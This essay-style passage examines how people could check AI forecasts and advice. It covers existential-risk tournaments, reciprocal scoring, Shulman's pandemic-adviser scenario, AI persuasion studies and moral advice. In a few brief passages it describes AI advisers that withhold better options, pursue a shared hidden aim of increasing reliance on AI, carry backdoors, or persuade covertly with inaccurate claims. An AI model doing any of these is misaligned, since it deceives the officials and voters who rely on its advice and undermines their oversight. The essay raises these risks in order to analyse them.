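Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would change other people's minds in the right direction, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones. Rose Hadshar explains, in an account written with the Institute, that for forecasts about years after 2030 the organisers scored participants on how closely they predicted each other's forecasts, as a substitute for accuracy.

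In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians. Hadshar gives the medians for AI, and the experts in those figures are the roughly 30 who specialised in AI.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
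|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of debate hardly narrowed these gaps. The Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. The format may partly explain this. In the discussion below the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting most of the question by the time they came. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. One reader gave the dropout rates as 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters.

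In a smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4), and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent (about 1 to 830). To bring a sceptic to 20 percent, an event before 2030 would have to be about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and few events provide evidence that strong.

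The medians also depend on who took part and how the organisers worded the question. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An Institute employee thought the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed, which is likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter.

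### The first 38 answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views about 2100, for any of the long-range risks it examined. The two groups were also about equally accurate.

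The individual questions suggest one reason. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, which on its own favours the experts by almost 4 to 1. But the experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change on both questions, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on carbon removal.

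Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

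### Why a quiet century proves little

The Institute will learn more in 2030, when the next group of questions resolves. The extinction forecasts differ for an arithmetical reason.

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe this century a probability of 1 percent and another gives it 10 percent. If the century passes without one, the first forecaster gave a probability of 99 percent to what happened, and the second gave it 90 percent. The evidence therefore favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who initially found the two equally credible would end the century with 52 percent confidence in the first. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 32 centuries without a catastrophe.

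A catastrophe would be more informative, favouring the second forecaster by 10 to 1, but people wanted the forecast to help them avoid one. An extinction would also leave fewer than 5,000 people alive to compare the forecasts.

The tournament's figures give the same result. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 1 percent forecast of extinction over the experts' 6 percent by only 1.05 to 1. For extinction caused by AI before 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001 percent and the experts' was 0.02 percent, so survival to 2030 will favour the superforecasters by only 1.0002 to 1.

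By the same calculation, evidence builds up much faster when forecasts cover many separate events. If the two forecasters disagreed by the same amount about 32 unrelated disasters next year, and none of them happened, that single year would produce the 20 to 1 ratio. Superforecasters earned their name this way, by answering large numbers of questions that resolved quickly. Extinction forecasts can't be tested like this because there is only one human species, just as a company has only one merger to decide.

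The checkable-only rule would therefore let people use a superhuman mind's forecasts for next week but not its warning that an experiment would raise the risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 10 percent, even though that warning could be the most valuable thing it knew.

### Late, unobservable and self-defeating forecasts

Some forecasts can be checked only many years later. For example, anyone will be able to check a forecast of how many countries have nuclear weapons in 2050, but not until that year. Even then, scoring a forecast can fail for practical reasons. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge, and that nobody may still be measuring the quantity a forecast was about.

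Other forecasts never resolve because they depend on a counterfactual, such as how many lives a mask mandate would save. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* why it can mislead to ask forecasters for the expected number of deaths with a mandate and without one, then subtract. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still correctly predict more deaths with a mandate.

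Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). They can observe counterfactuals by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and watching what follows. This should show how much worse an AI is at cause and effect than at ordinary prediction, at least for Freeciv. About a year earlier, the Institute had found AI systems much worse at "if" questions than at plain ones.

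A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose a trusted adviser warns that a country will build a nuclear bomb within ten years, its neighbours respond with sanctions and inspections, and the country never builds one. The warning then looks like a false alarm. Keeping the forecast secret until the ten years were up would make the test fair, but nobody could act on the warning.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

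In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions included how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons and back this up with a verifiable test, and how national borders might change. The last of the 25-year questions resolved in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers.

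Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. So long-range skill seems to exist in at least one field, and the short-range results gave some indication of which fields have it.

Tetlock and colleagues chose topics on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. Borders and nuclear status change slowly, but not so slowly that "no change" is always right, and asking about many countries gives many outcomes to score. A forecast of extinction has neither advantage. Their study was also a sideline to a larger project, with small samples, a flawed probability scale and little time for the forecasters to think, and they write that it is surprising they found anything worth publishing.

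They then rescored the forecasts as though history had turned out differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Even after a twenty-five-year wait, the ranking of the forecasters depended partly on which events happened to occur.

The same article warns about a mistake in how people combine risk over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4 percent. Averaging the yearly figures gives 1 percent for the century, and adding them gives 100 percent. Comparing a forecaster's yearly and century figures could catch either mistake today, though it couldn't show that 1 percent a year was right.

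### Paying forecasters to predict each other

On ordinary questions, organisers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 30 percent can expect the lowest score by reporting 30 percent, but the score can't be calculated without an outcome.

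Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, in which forecasts are scored against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median. The penalty is (r − m)², where r is the forecaster's answer and m is that median, so the best answer is whatever the forecaster expects m to be. If the other group is skilled and careful, the best way to predict its median should be to estimate the truth carefully.

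People could also do well by all being lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once everyone expects the others to say zero, nobody gains by saying anything else. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, zero can no longer win, so they have to do it too. This solution assumes that people who work hard will reach the same answer, which is a big assumption on a question about extinction.

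In an experiment on questions whose answers later became known, forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored on real outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive, which is good evidence that the method makes people try. In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their answers converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking of policies holds up well in hindsight. But nobody saw the pandemic without the policies, so the ranking can be compared only with other people's estimates.

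Neither study deals with an error that everyone shares. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 10 percent, but almost everyone in both groups believes it is 1 percent. A forecaster who correctly reports 10 percent is 9 percentage points from the other group's median and receives a penalty of 81, while those who report 1 percent receive none. A forecaster who knows the true risk and knows what the others believe therefore has a reason not to report it.

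Karger and colleagues suggest using big groups as a partial remedy for private information. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10 percent chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so it is safe to use the article. This works because finding an article is partly luck, but people who learned the same wrong theory at university do not make independent mistakes. Mistakes by copies of one AI would be even less independent.

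The 2022 tournament shows that the scores can be hard to interpret. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for the whole group. If people who are good at predicting forecasts are also good at predicting events, this is a reason to worry less. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and were no better at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may just know how the others think.

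*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, still argues that the method is worth using. They expect its value in lives saved to be massive even if it improves forecasts only slightly, and only for the next one to five years. That is a reasonable case for trying it, but the figures for 2100 remain just as uncertain.

### Markets without an outcome

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version that works even if no one ever learns the outcome. Forecasters report their probabilities one after another, and after each report the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organisers pay all but a few of the forecasters according to how close they came to the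 final report.

The design relies on the last forecaster knowing more than the earlier ones. Suppose you believe that an event has a 40 percent chance. The person after you will see your report and one new piece of evidence, which is equally likely to move them to 60 percent or to 20 percent. You can't tell which, but the average is 40, so 40 is your best report. In general, if later forecasters know everything you know and reason correctly, your expectation of their answer is the same as your own answer. The scoring formula rewards exactly that expectation. With p as your report and q as the final one, you receive

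q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

plus whatever fixed sum makes it worth taking part. On average you do best by setting p equal to the q you expect.

This design doesn't catch an error that every forecaster shares, because the final forecaster may have more evidence but interpret it with the same wrong theory. If everyone on the list believes that a certain kind of reactor can't explode, the final forecaster will report that too, and the organisers will pay the people who agreed.

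A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), is harsher about a simpler idea, an ordinary market that pays traders according to its closing price. Such a contract is worth only what later traders will pay for it, so the reviewer calls the market a bubble. In one market settled this way, traders were right 75 percent of the time about whether other scientists would be able to replicate published findings. But they had expected the replications to decide their bets, and the organisers used the final prices because the replications took so long. The traders' accuracy is therefore no evidence about how people behave when they know that no result is coming.

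### When the trend changes

Reciprocal scoring needs people who are already known to be good forecasters, so it matters how far ahead a good record is evidence of skill. The records are for short-range forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest on world events, for the first time. It also describes a 2015 study which found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

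Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI, a field where many questions resolved quickly. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when an AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

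Todd had argued in 2025 that AI might advance very quickly, so these results favor his view, but he also reports his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He says that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible given the evidence he had but turned out to be wrong.

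Some forecasters did anticipate the change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, almost exactly the actual score. The median for a test of hacking skill was 20 points too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Some of the specialists who spoke to Alexander doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem. Alexander thinks it is, because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they still gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

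Todd could correct himself because he kept finding out whether his forecasts were right. By the end of 2025 he had seen that the faster trend was holding, and his later forecasts were more accurate. A forecaster of extinction gets no such feedback. Someone who always predicts that next year will be much like this one can build up an excellent record, as the tournament's no-change rule did, and that record will look best just before the year the prediction fails.

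## Political advice: an AI adviser in a pandemic

Even if a forecaster had predicted the COVID-19 pandemic, governments would still have faced harder questions, such as whether to close schools and how much to pay for a vaccine that might not work. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that trustworthy superhuman AI advisers would have improved decisions at almost every stage of the pandemic.

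### Shulman's alternative pandemic

Shulman's account starts before the outbreak, when scientists already knew that coronaviruses were dangerous because two of them had caused SARS and MERS. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion, and thinks it would have been worth spending up to $100 billion a year on prevention. That spending would pay for itself if it prevented one such pandemic a century. It could have funded sensors and surveillance networks that identified the new virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

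Officials in Wuhan may have been slow to report bad news because they feared for their careers. An AI that read the local evidence could have warned China's leaders how much a pandemic would damage the country and their own standing. Another AI could have advised the local officials to report the outbreak, and they could have defended themselves by saying they had followed its advice.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control developed a faulty test and meanwhile prevented others from testing. Shulman thinks an AI could have shown the president how this would affect the spread of the disease and his chances of re-election, and that the forecast would have pushed him to overrule the agency.

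Shulman thinks Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before trials had finished, should have had at least ten times as much money. He estimates that European governments that haggled over prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He would also have used challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine works. An AI could have pointed out each avoidable delay, such as when a commission went home for the weekend instead of deciding three days earlier.

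Shulman tells this story knowing that the vaccines worked, but in April 2020 an adviser who recommended the same spending would have been recommending a gamble. Shulman argues that people who understood vaccines well were already more likely to think they could arrive quickly, while the doubters relied too much on how slow earlier trials had been. If he is right, the evidence was available at the time, though hindsight makes it easy to assume that the people who turned out to be right understood vaccines better.

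### One recommendation in parts

Suppose that in April 2020 an AI advises a government to spend an extra $20 billion on factories for several vaccines that are still in trials. It estimates the benefit as

p × m × C

where p is the chance that at least one of the vaccines works, m is the number of months by which the money brings it forward, and C is the cost of each month of pandemic. With invented values of 50 percent, two months and $100 billion, the expected benefit is $100 billion, five times the cost. Anyone can check the multiplication. The claims behind it are harder to check.

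| Part of the advice | Example | When people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Builders have quoted $20 billion for the factories | Before the decision |
| Short-range forecast | Infections will double in ten days | Before the decision, if it can wait |
| Longer forecast | At least one of the vaccines will work | Only afterwards |
| Causal claim | The money will bring the vaccine forward by two months | Never with certainty |
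| Guess about rivals | Other governments will take the supply if we hesitate | Never, if we don't hesitate |
| Guess about voters | Voters will forgive us if every vaccine fails | Only if they all fail |
| Value judgment | Avoiding a month of pandemic is worth $100 billion | Never |

Even an AI adviser's factual claims need checking. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9 percent of chatbots' answers about how and when to vote were wrong or out of date. A voter can catch such errors by looking up the official deadlines.

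Checking the short-range forecasts takes time. If the government spends two weeks finding out whether the AI is good at predicting infections, and the factories open two weeks later as a result, the expected benefit falls by $25 billion, which is more than the factories cost.

If a vaccine arrives in December, nobody will see when it would have arrived without the money. Researchers could compare countries that paid more with countries that paid less, but those countries also differ in wealth, drug companies and much else. Economic data alone can't determine the value of getting a vaccine a month sooner, because somebody has to decide how many dollars to count for a death or a child's lost month of school.

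The government doesn't need to trust every number, though. If a month is worth $100 billion, the factories pay for themselves whenever p × m is more than 0.2. For example, they would be worth building if they brought the vaccine forward by half a month, as long as the chance of success was above 40 percent. Officials could ask their own scientists whether the true figures might be worse than that, which is easier than estimating them exactly. Shulman's example is a favourable one for AI advice because the benefits he describes are so much larger than the costs, while in many political decisions the two are closer.

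This method also can't reveal what the adviser has left out. A hostile AI could give honest values for p, m and C but not mention a cheaper plan that would save three months.

Under the checkable-only rule, the government could accept the facts, and the short-range forecasts if it waited to see whether they came true. It would have to get everything else from human advisers, whose causal claims and guesses are no easier to check.

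### Why leaders might listen

Shulman expects leaders to listen mainly because good advice would help them stay in power. A president could use an AI that political allies had built or audited, without first persuading the whole country to trust it. Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the November 2020 election, so advice on winning would have included how to speed up vaccines. Presidents never have enough experts they trust to carry out a policy, and AI could also do much of that work.

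He also expects AI advice to change who gets the blame. A politician who paid for a vaccine that failed could say that a trusted AI had recommended it. If the advice was public, a politician who rejected it and turned out to be wrong would look much worse. But officials who escape blame by following an AI have little reason to look for its mistakes.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised several objections with him. No matter how intelligent an adviser is, it may be unable to answer some questions about society without experiments that nobody can run. Many people might distrust even an AI with an excellent track record. And politics is a struggle for power, so the president's opponents could have asked their own AIs how to delay the vaccine until after the election.

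Shulman replied to the first objection that some people already forecast such things better than others, so improvement must be possible. That shows forecasting skill exists, but a government also has to recognise it, and it can't do so by counting correct answers when the questions never resolve.

On trust, Shulman replied that leaders need only trust their own AIs, and that even 5 percent of voters could swing elections if they took AI advice seriously. Relying on such an AI works well when leaders want what the public needs, as Shulman says Trump did with vaccines. But a leader who faces an election three weeks after the first cases might be more likely to win by hiding them, and an AI that aimed only at re-election would then recommend doing so.

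Shulman said that most people would be horrified by a party that deliberately prolonged a pandemic, so such sabotage could succeed only if voters blamed the wrong side. AI could help them blame the right one, for instance by separating the damage a hurricane did from the damage caused by a poor government response. But voters would have to take the AI's answer on trust, because they couldn't observe how much damage a better response would have prevented.

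Shulman doesn't take that trust for granted, and says people's ability to verify that an AI is honest could be critical. His best guess is that AI will greatly improve public knowledge, but he thinks it could also make things much worse, because people may ask for AIs that protect their political or religious beliefs from doubt.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Even an AI that really does know best may have no right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund argues that superior knowledge is not enough to give anyone that right. *Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the argument he opposes, the case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. According to that argument, political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and people who know the answers should rule, so the elite should rule.

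Estlund accepts that political questions have true answers and that some people know more of them than others, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a philosophy blog, gives the example of a dietitian who knows better than her relative what the relative should eat, but has no authority over the relative's diet.

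In Estlund's view, political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan at Cato Unbound (2006), he considered the idea of giving more political power to college graduates or economists. He objected that a reasonable citizen could suspect these groups of bias, given the history of such arrangements. That suspicion was enough for his objection, and he didn't claim that the groups are biased.

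In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test came close to a circular defense of democracy, because if reasonable people are just those who accept majority rule, the test assumes what it was supposed to prove. That is a serious difficulty for a theory of why majorities may rule, but it doesn't show that expertise gives anyone the right to rule, just as the dietitian's knowledge gives her no right to take away the cake.

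Estlund's argument seems not to apply to a government that is free to reject an AI's advice, because the AI is not its boss. But citizens are not free to reject a lockdown that the government orders on that advice. Telling them "the AI recommended it" would not justify the order, because reasonable citizens can doubt a company's AI at least as easily as they can doubt an economist. Ministers would need reasons they could explain and defend. This would be easiest for the checkable parts of the advice, since anyone who doubted those could check them.

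Ministers may also be less free to reject the AI's advice than they look. If voters punish any politician who ignored the AI before something went wrong, a minister who can't assess the advice will find it very risky to refuse. The philosopher Anne Jeffrey, who defends a limited form of epistocracy, proposes that expert institutions issue only directives that leave citizens several workable options. An AI could likewise give a government three vaccine plans, with the costs and risks of each. It would still have a lot of influence, because it would have chosen the three plans.

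### Persuasion without truth

Freedom to reject advice would be a better safeguard if false advice were less convincing than true advice, but the evidence that it is less convincing is weak. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

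The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had three weeks' notice and voted on which proposals to argue for. A conversation with the AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat about something non-political. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

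The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied.

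Those findings about accuracy are correlations. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly. Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI told to argue either for or against it. The AI persuaded people in both directions, and it was not consistently more persuasive when arguing against the conspiracy. People also reported more trust in AI after it had argued for the conspiracy.

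The AI's arguments against the conspiracy had some advantages over its arguments for it. They produced more of the large changes of mind, and later corrections undid the effect of the arguments for the conspiracy. Telling the AI to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but this depends on whoever writes the AI's instructions choosing to include that requirement.

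Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn over time which advisers to trust only if they learn the right answers. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, they went on to trust the helpful AI 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent. A government deciding whether to build vaccine factories would be closer to the situation without feedback.

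*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a more reassuring result about voters. The experiment randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

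Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. But a minister who asks an AI whether to buy vaccines has started a conversation on that subject, so the result for open conversations is more relevant here. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a minister would have signed the contract by then.

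### Advisers built by rivals

A minister who can't judge an argument by how convincing it sounds could ask a second adviser. Shulman suggests using AIs built by people who distrust each other. American conservatives might trust Grok, from Elon Musk's company, more than they trust ChatGPT. If Grok told conservatives things they didn't want to hear, ChatGPT did the same to progressives, and the two agreed, even people who couldn't follow the details would have some reason to believe them. Shulman compares this to scientists of different religions who all accept plate tectonics. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) similarly proposes that groups with different politics train their own truth-seeking AIs and see where the answers agree.

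Agreement between AI advisers is only a partial check, and it is worth less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two AIs each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will both be right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent, so when they agree, they are right 94 percent of the time. Now suppose that on half of all questions they rely on the same source and give the same answer. They will both be right 72 percent of the time and both wrong 12 percent, so when they agree, they are right only 86 percent of the time. If they always rely on the same source, they always agree and are right 80 percent of the time, the same as one AI alone.

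Rival companies train their AIs on much of the same text, so their AIs may make the same mistakes. In earlier experiments, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. The researcher David Rand told AFP that they had probably picked this up from patterns in their training data (*Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). In early 2020, an American and a Chinese AI that had learned from the same medical literature might both have said that a vaccine would take many years, because earlier vaccines had.

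An answer is better evidence when it goes against the interests of the people who built the AI. Shulman imagines Grok telling conservatives that opposition to vaccines is killing their own voters. But rival companies sometimes want the same thing. If a government asked how strictly to regulate AI companies, the AIs of three competitors might all recommend light regulation. The AIs might also share an aim that none of their builders has, such as getting governments to rely on AI more, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal it.

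The comparison also has to involve AIs built to find the truth. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns in the 2026 midterms texted voters using AIs loaded with their own approved material, so opposing campaigns' AIs will disagree by design. Even a general-purpose chatbot may not give everyone the same answer. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test in which 160 Americans asked ChatGPT election questions with its memory of their past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Officials could avoid this shift by asking each AI the same question from a new account.

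Letting the rival AIs argue in front of a minister would be riskier, because the minister might simply choose the more persuasive model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

A country that is far behind in AI may have no good AI adviser of its own for comparison. A rival's AI could contain a backdoor, a hidden feature that makes it behave differently when it receives a secret signal. Shulman said existing methods could not reliably rule this out, and he urged governments to fund research on the problem.

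Officials would learn more from comparing the parts of the advice than from the final recommendations. Two AIs might agree that the factories cost $20 billion and have an even chance of bringing a vaccine forward by two months. One might value each month at $100 billion and recommend building them. The other might give less weight to deaths among the very old, value each month at $15 billion, and recommend against building them. Ministers and voters could then argue about how to value those deaths without having to decide which AI forecasts better.

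## Moral advice: asking an AI what is right

Ministers who can't agree on what a month of pandemic is worth could also ask an AI, but they couldn't check its answer. People already ask chatbots for moral advice, and researchers have tested how good that advice seems.

### A chatbot and a newspaper ethicist

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The questions range from infidelity to whether it's all right to move unattended beach gear. Dillion and colleagues compared his advice with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. People rated the model's advice higher, including for trustworthiness and correctness.

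Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that the raters in such studies were laypeople, who might miss subtle flaws, and that GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training. They therefore asked an older model, GPT-4, for advice on 20 dilemmas that the column had published after that model's release. They showed it one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in his style. The judges were 100 people from an online panel, 69 business students and 17 experts, most of them academics and the rest clergy. None of the judges knew which answers came from the AI.

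Judges who scored the answers one at a time found the AI's about as useful as Appiah's. Judges who saw both answers to a dilemma preferred the AI's 57 percent of the time. The figure was 59.6 percent for the online panel, 55.5 percent for the experts and 51.3 percent for the business students, though the preference in the last two groups could be due to chance.

A second experiment randomly divided 642 people into three groups. People who saw only the dilemmas said they would rather consult an AI than a human expert 27.4 percent of the time. Those who read both answers found the AI's more useful 46.8 percent of the time when the answers were labelled by source, and 53.7 percent of the time when they weren't. Reading the advice seems to have made people less averse to the AI, but the first group was asked whom they would consult, while the other two were asked which answer was more useful.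 Because those two groups answered the same question, their results can be compared more directly.

All these figures measure how good the advice seemed, because nobody had an answer key. Suppose a newspaper in Charleston had run the same experiment in 1850, with a letter from a reader who had found a runaway slave in his barn. The raters, clergy included, might well have preferred the advice to send the man back. Today's raters may also share moral errors that they can't see.

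Ratings also reward good writing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of humans. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to style and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues made the styles similar, but acknowledge that their judges still rated substance and delivery together.

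Some faults show up only when someone compares an adviser's answers with each other. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which AI models preferred inaction to action even more strongly than people do. The models also had a systematic yes–no bias, which people didn't. If an adviser answers "no" both to "May I tell her?" and to "Would it be wrong to tell her?", anyone can see the contradiction without knowing which answer is right. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian, or more concerned with total benefit, from one version to the next. That could be moral progress or a side effect of training, and asking readers which version they prefer wouldn't settle it.

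### The credentials problem

If ratings can't identify a good moral adviser, people need some other way to choose one. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that they have no such way, and calls this the credentials problem.

1. A moral expert reliably gives correct advice on hard moral questions and can justify it.
2. To recognise that someone's advice is reliably correct, you need to know the correct answers to hard moral questions.
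3. People who know those answers don't need the expert.
4. People who need the expert don't know those answers, so they can't recognise the expert.

Fanatics also act on their own advice, so a client can't identify a real expert by checking for this. Cholbi (2018) later argues, in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, that a moral expert has to know the correct moral theory, so if utilitarianism is correct, the expert must be a utilitarian. To confirm that an adviser meets this requirement, a client would first have to settle one of the oldest disputes in philosophy.

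The second step looks too strong, because it would also imply that patients can't find a good surgeon. Laypeople recognise experts in other fields without knowing what the experts know. They can see that eclipses arrive at the minute astronomers predicted years earlier, and that the bridges engineers build stay up. Where laypeople can't see a result, as with a long proof, they can at least see that mathematicians agree about it.

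Moral claims offer much less to check. "Eating meat is wrong" doesn't imply that anything observable will happen. An adviser may correctly predict that a lie will come out, but that shows knowledge of people, not of right and wrong. An engineer's advice can be tested by whether the bridge stays up, and the closest moral equivalent would be a person who has followed the adviser for years and lived well. But if she gave away half her salary on its advice and now has a smaller flat and no car, whether she has lived well is itself a moral question.

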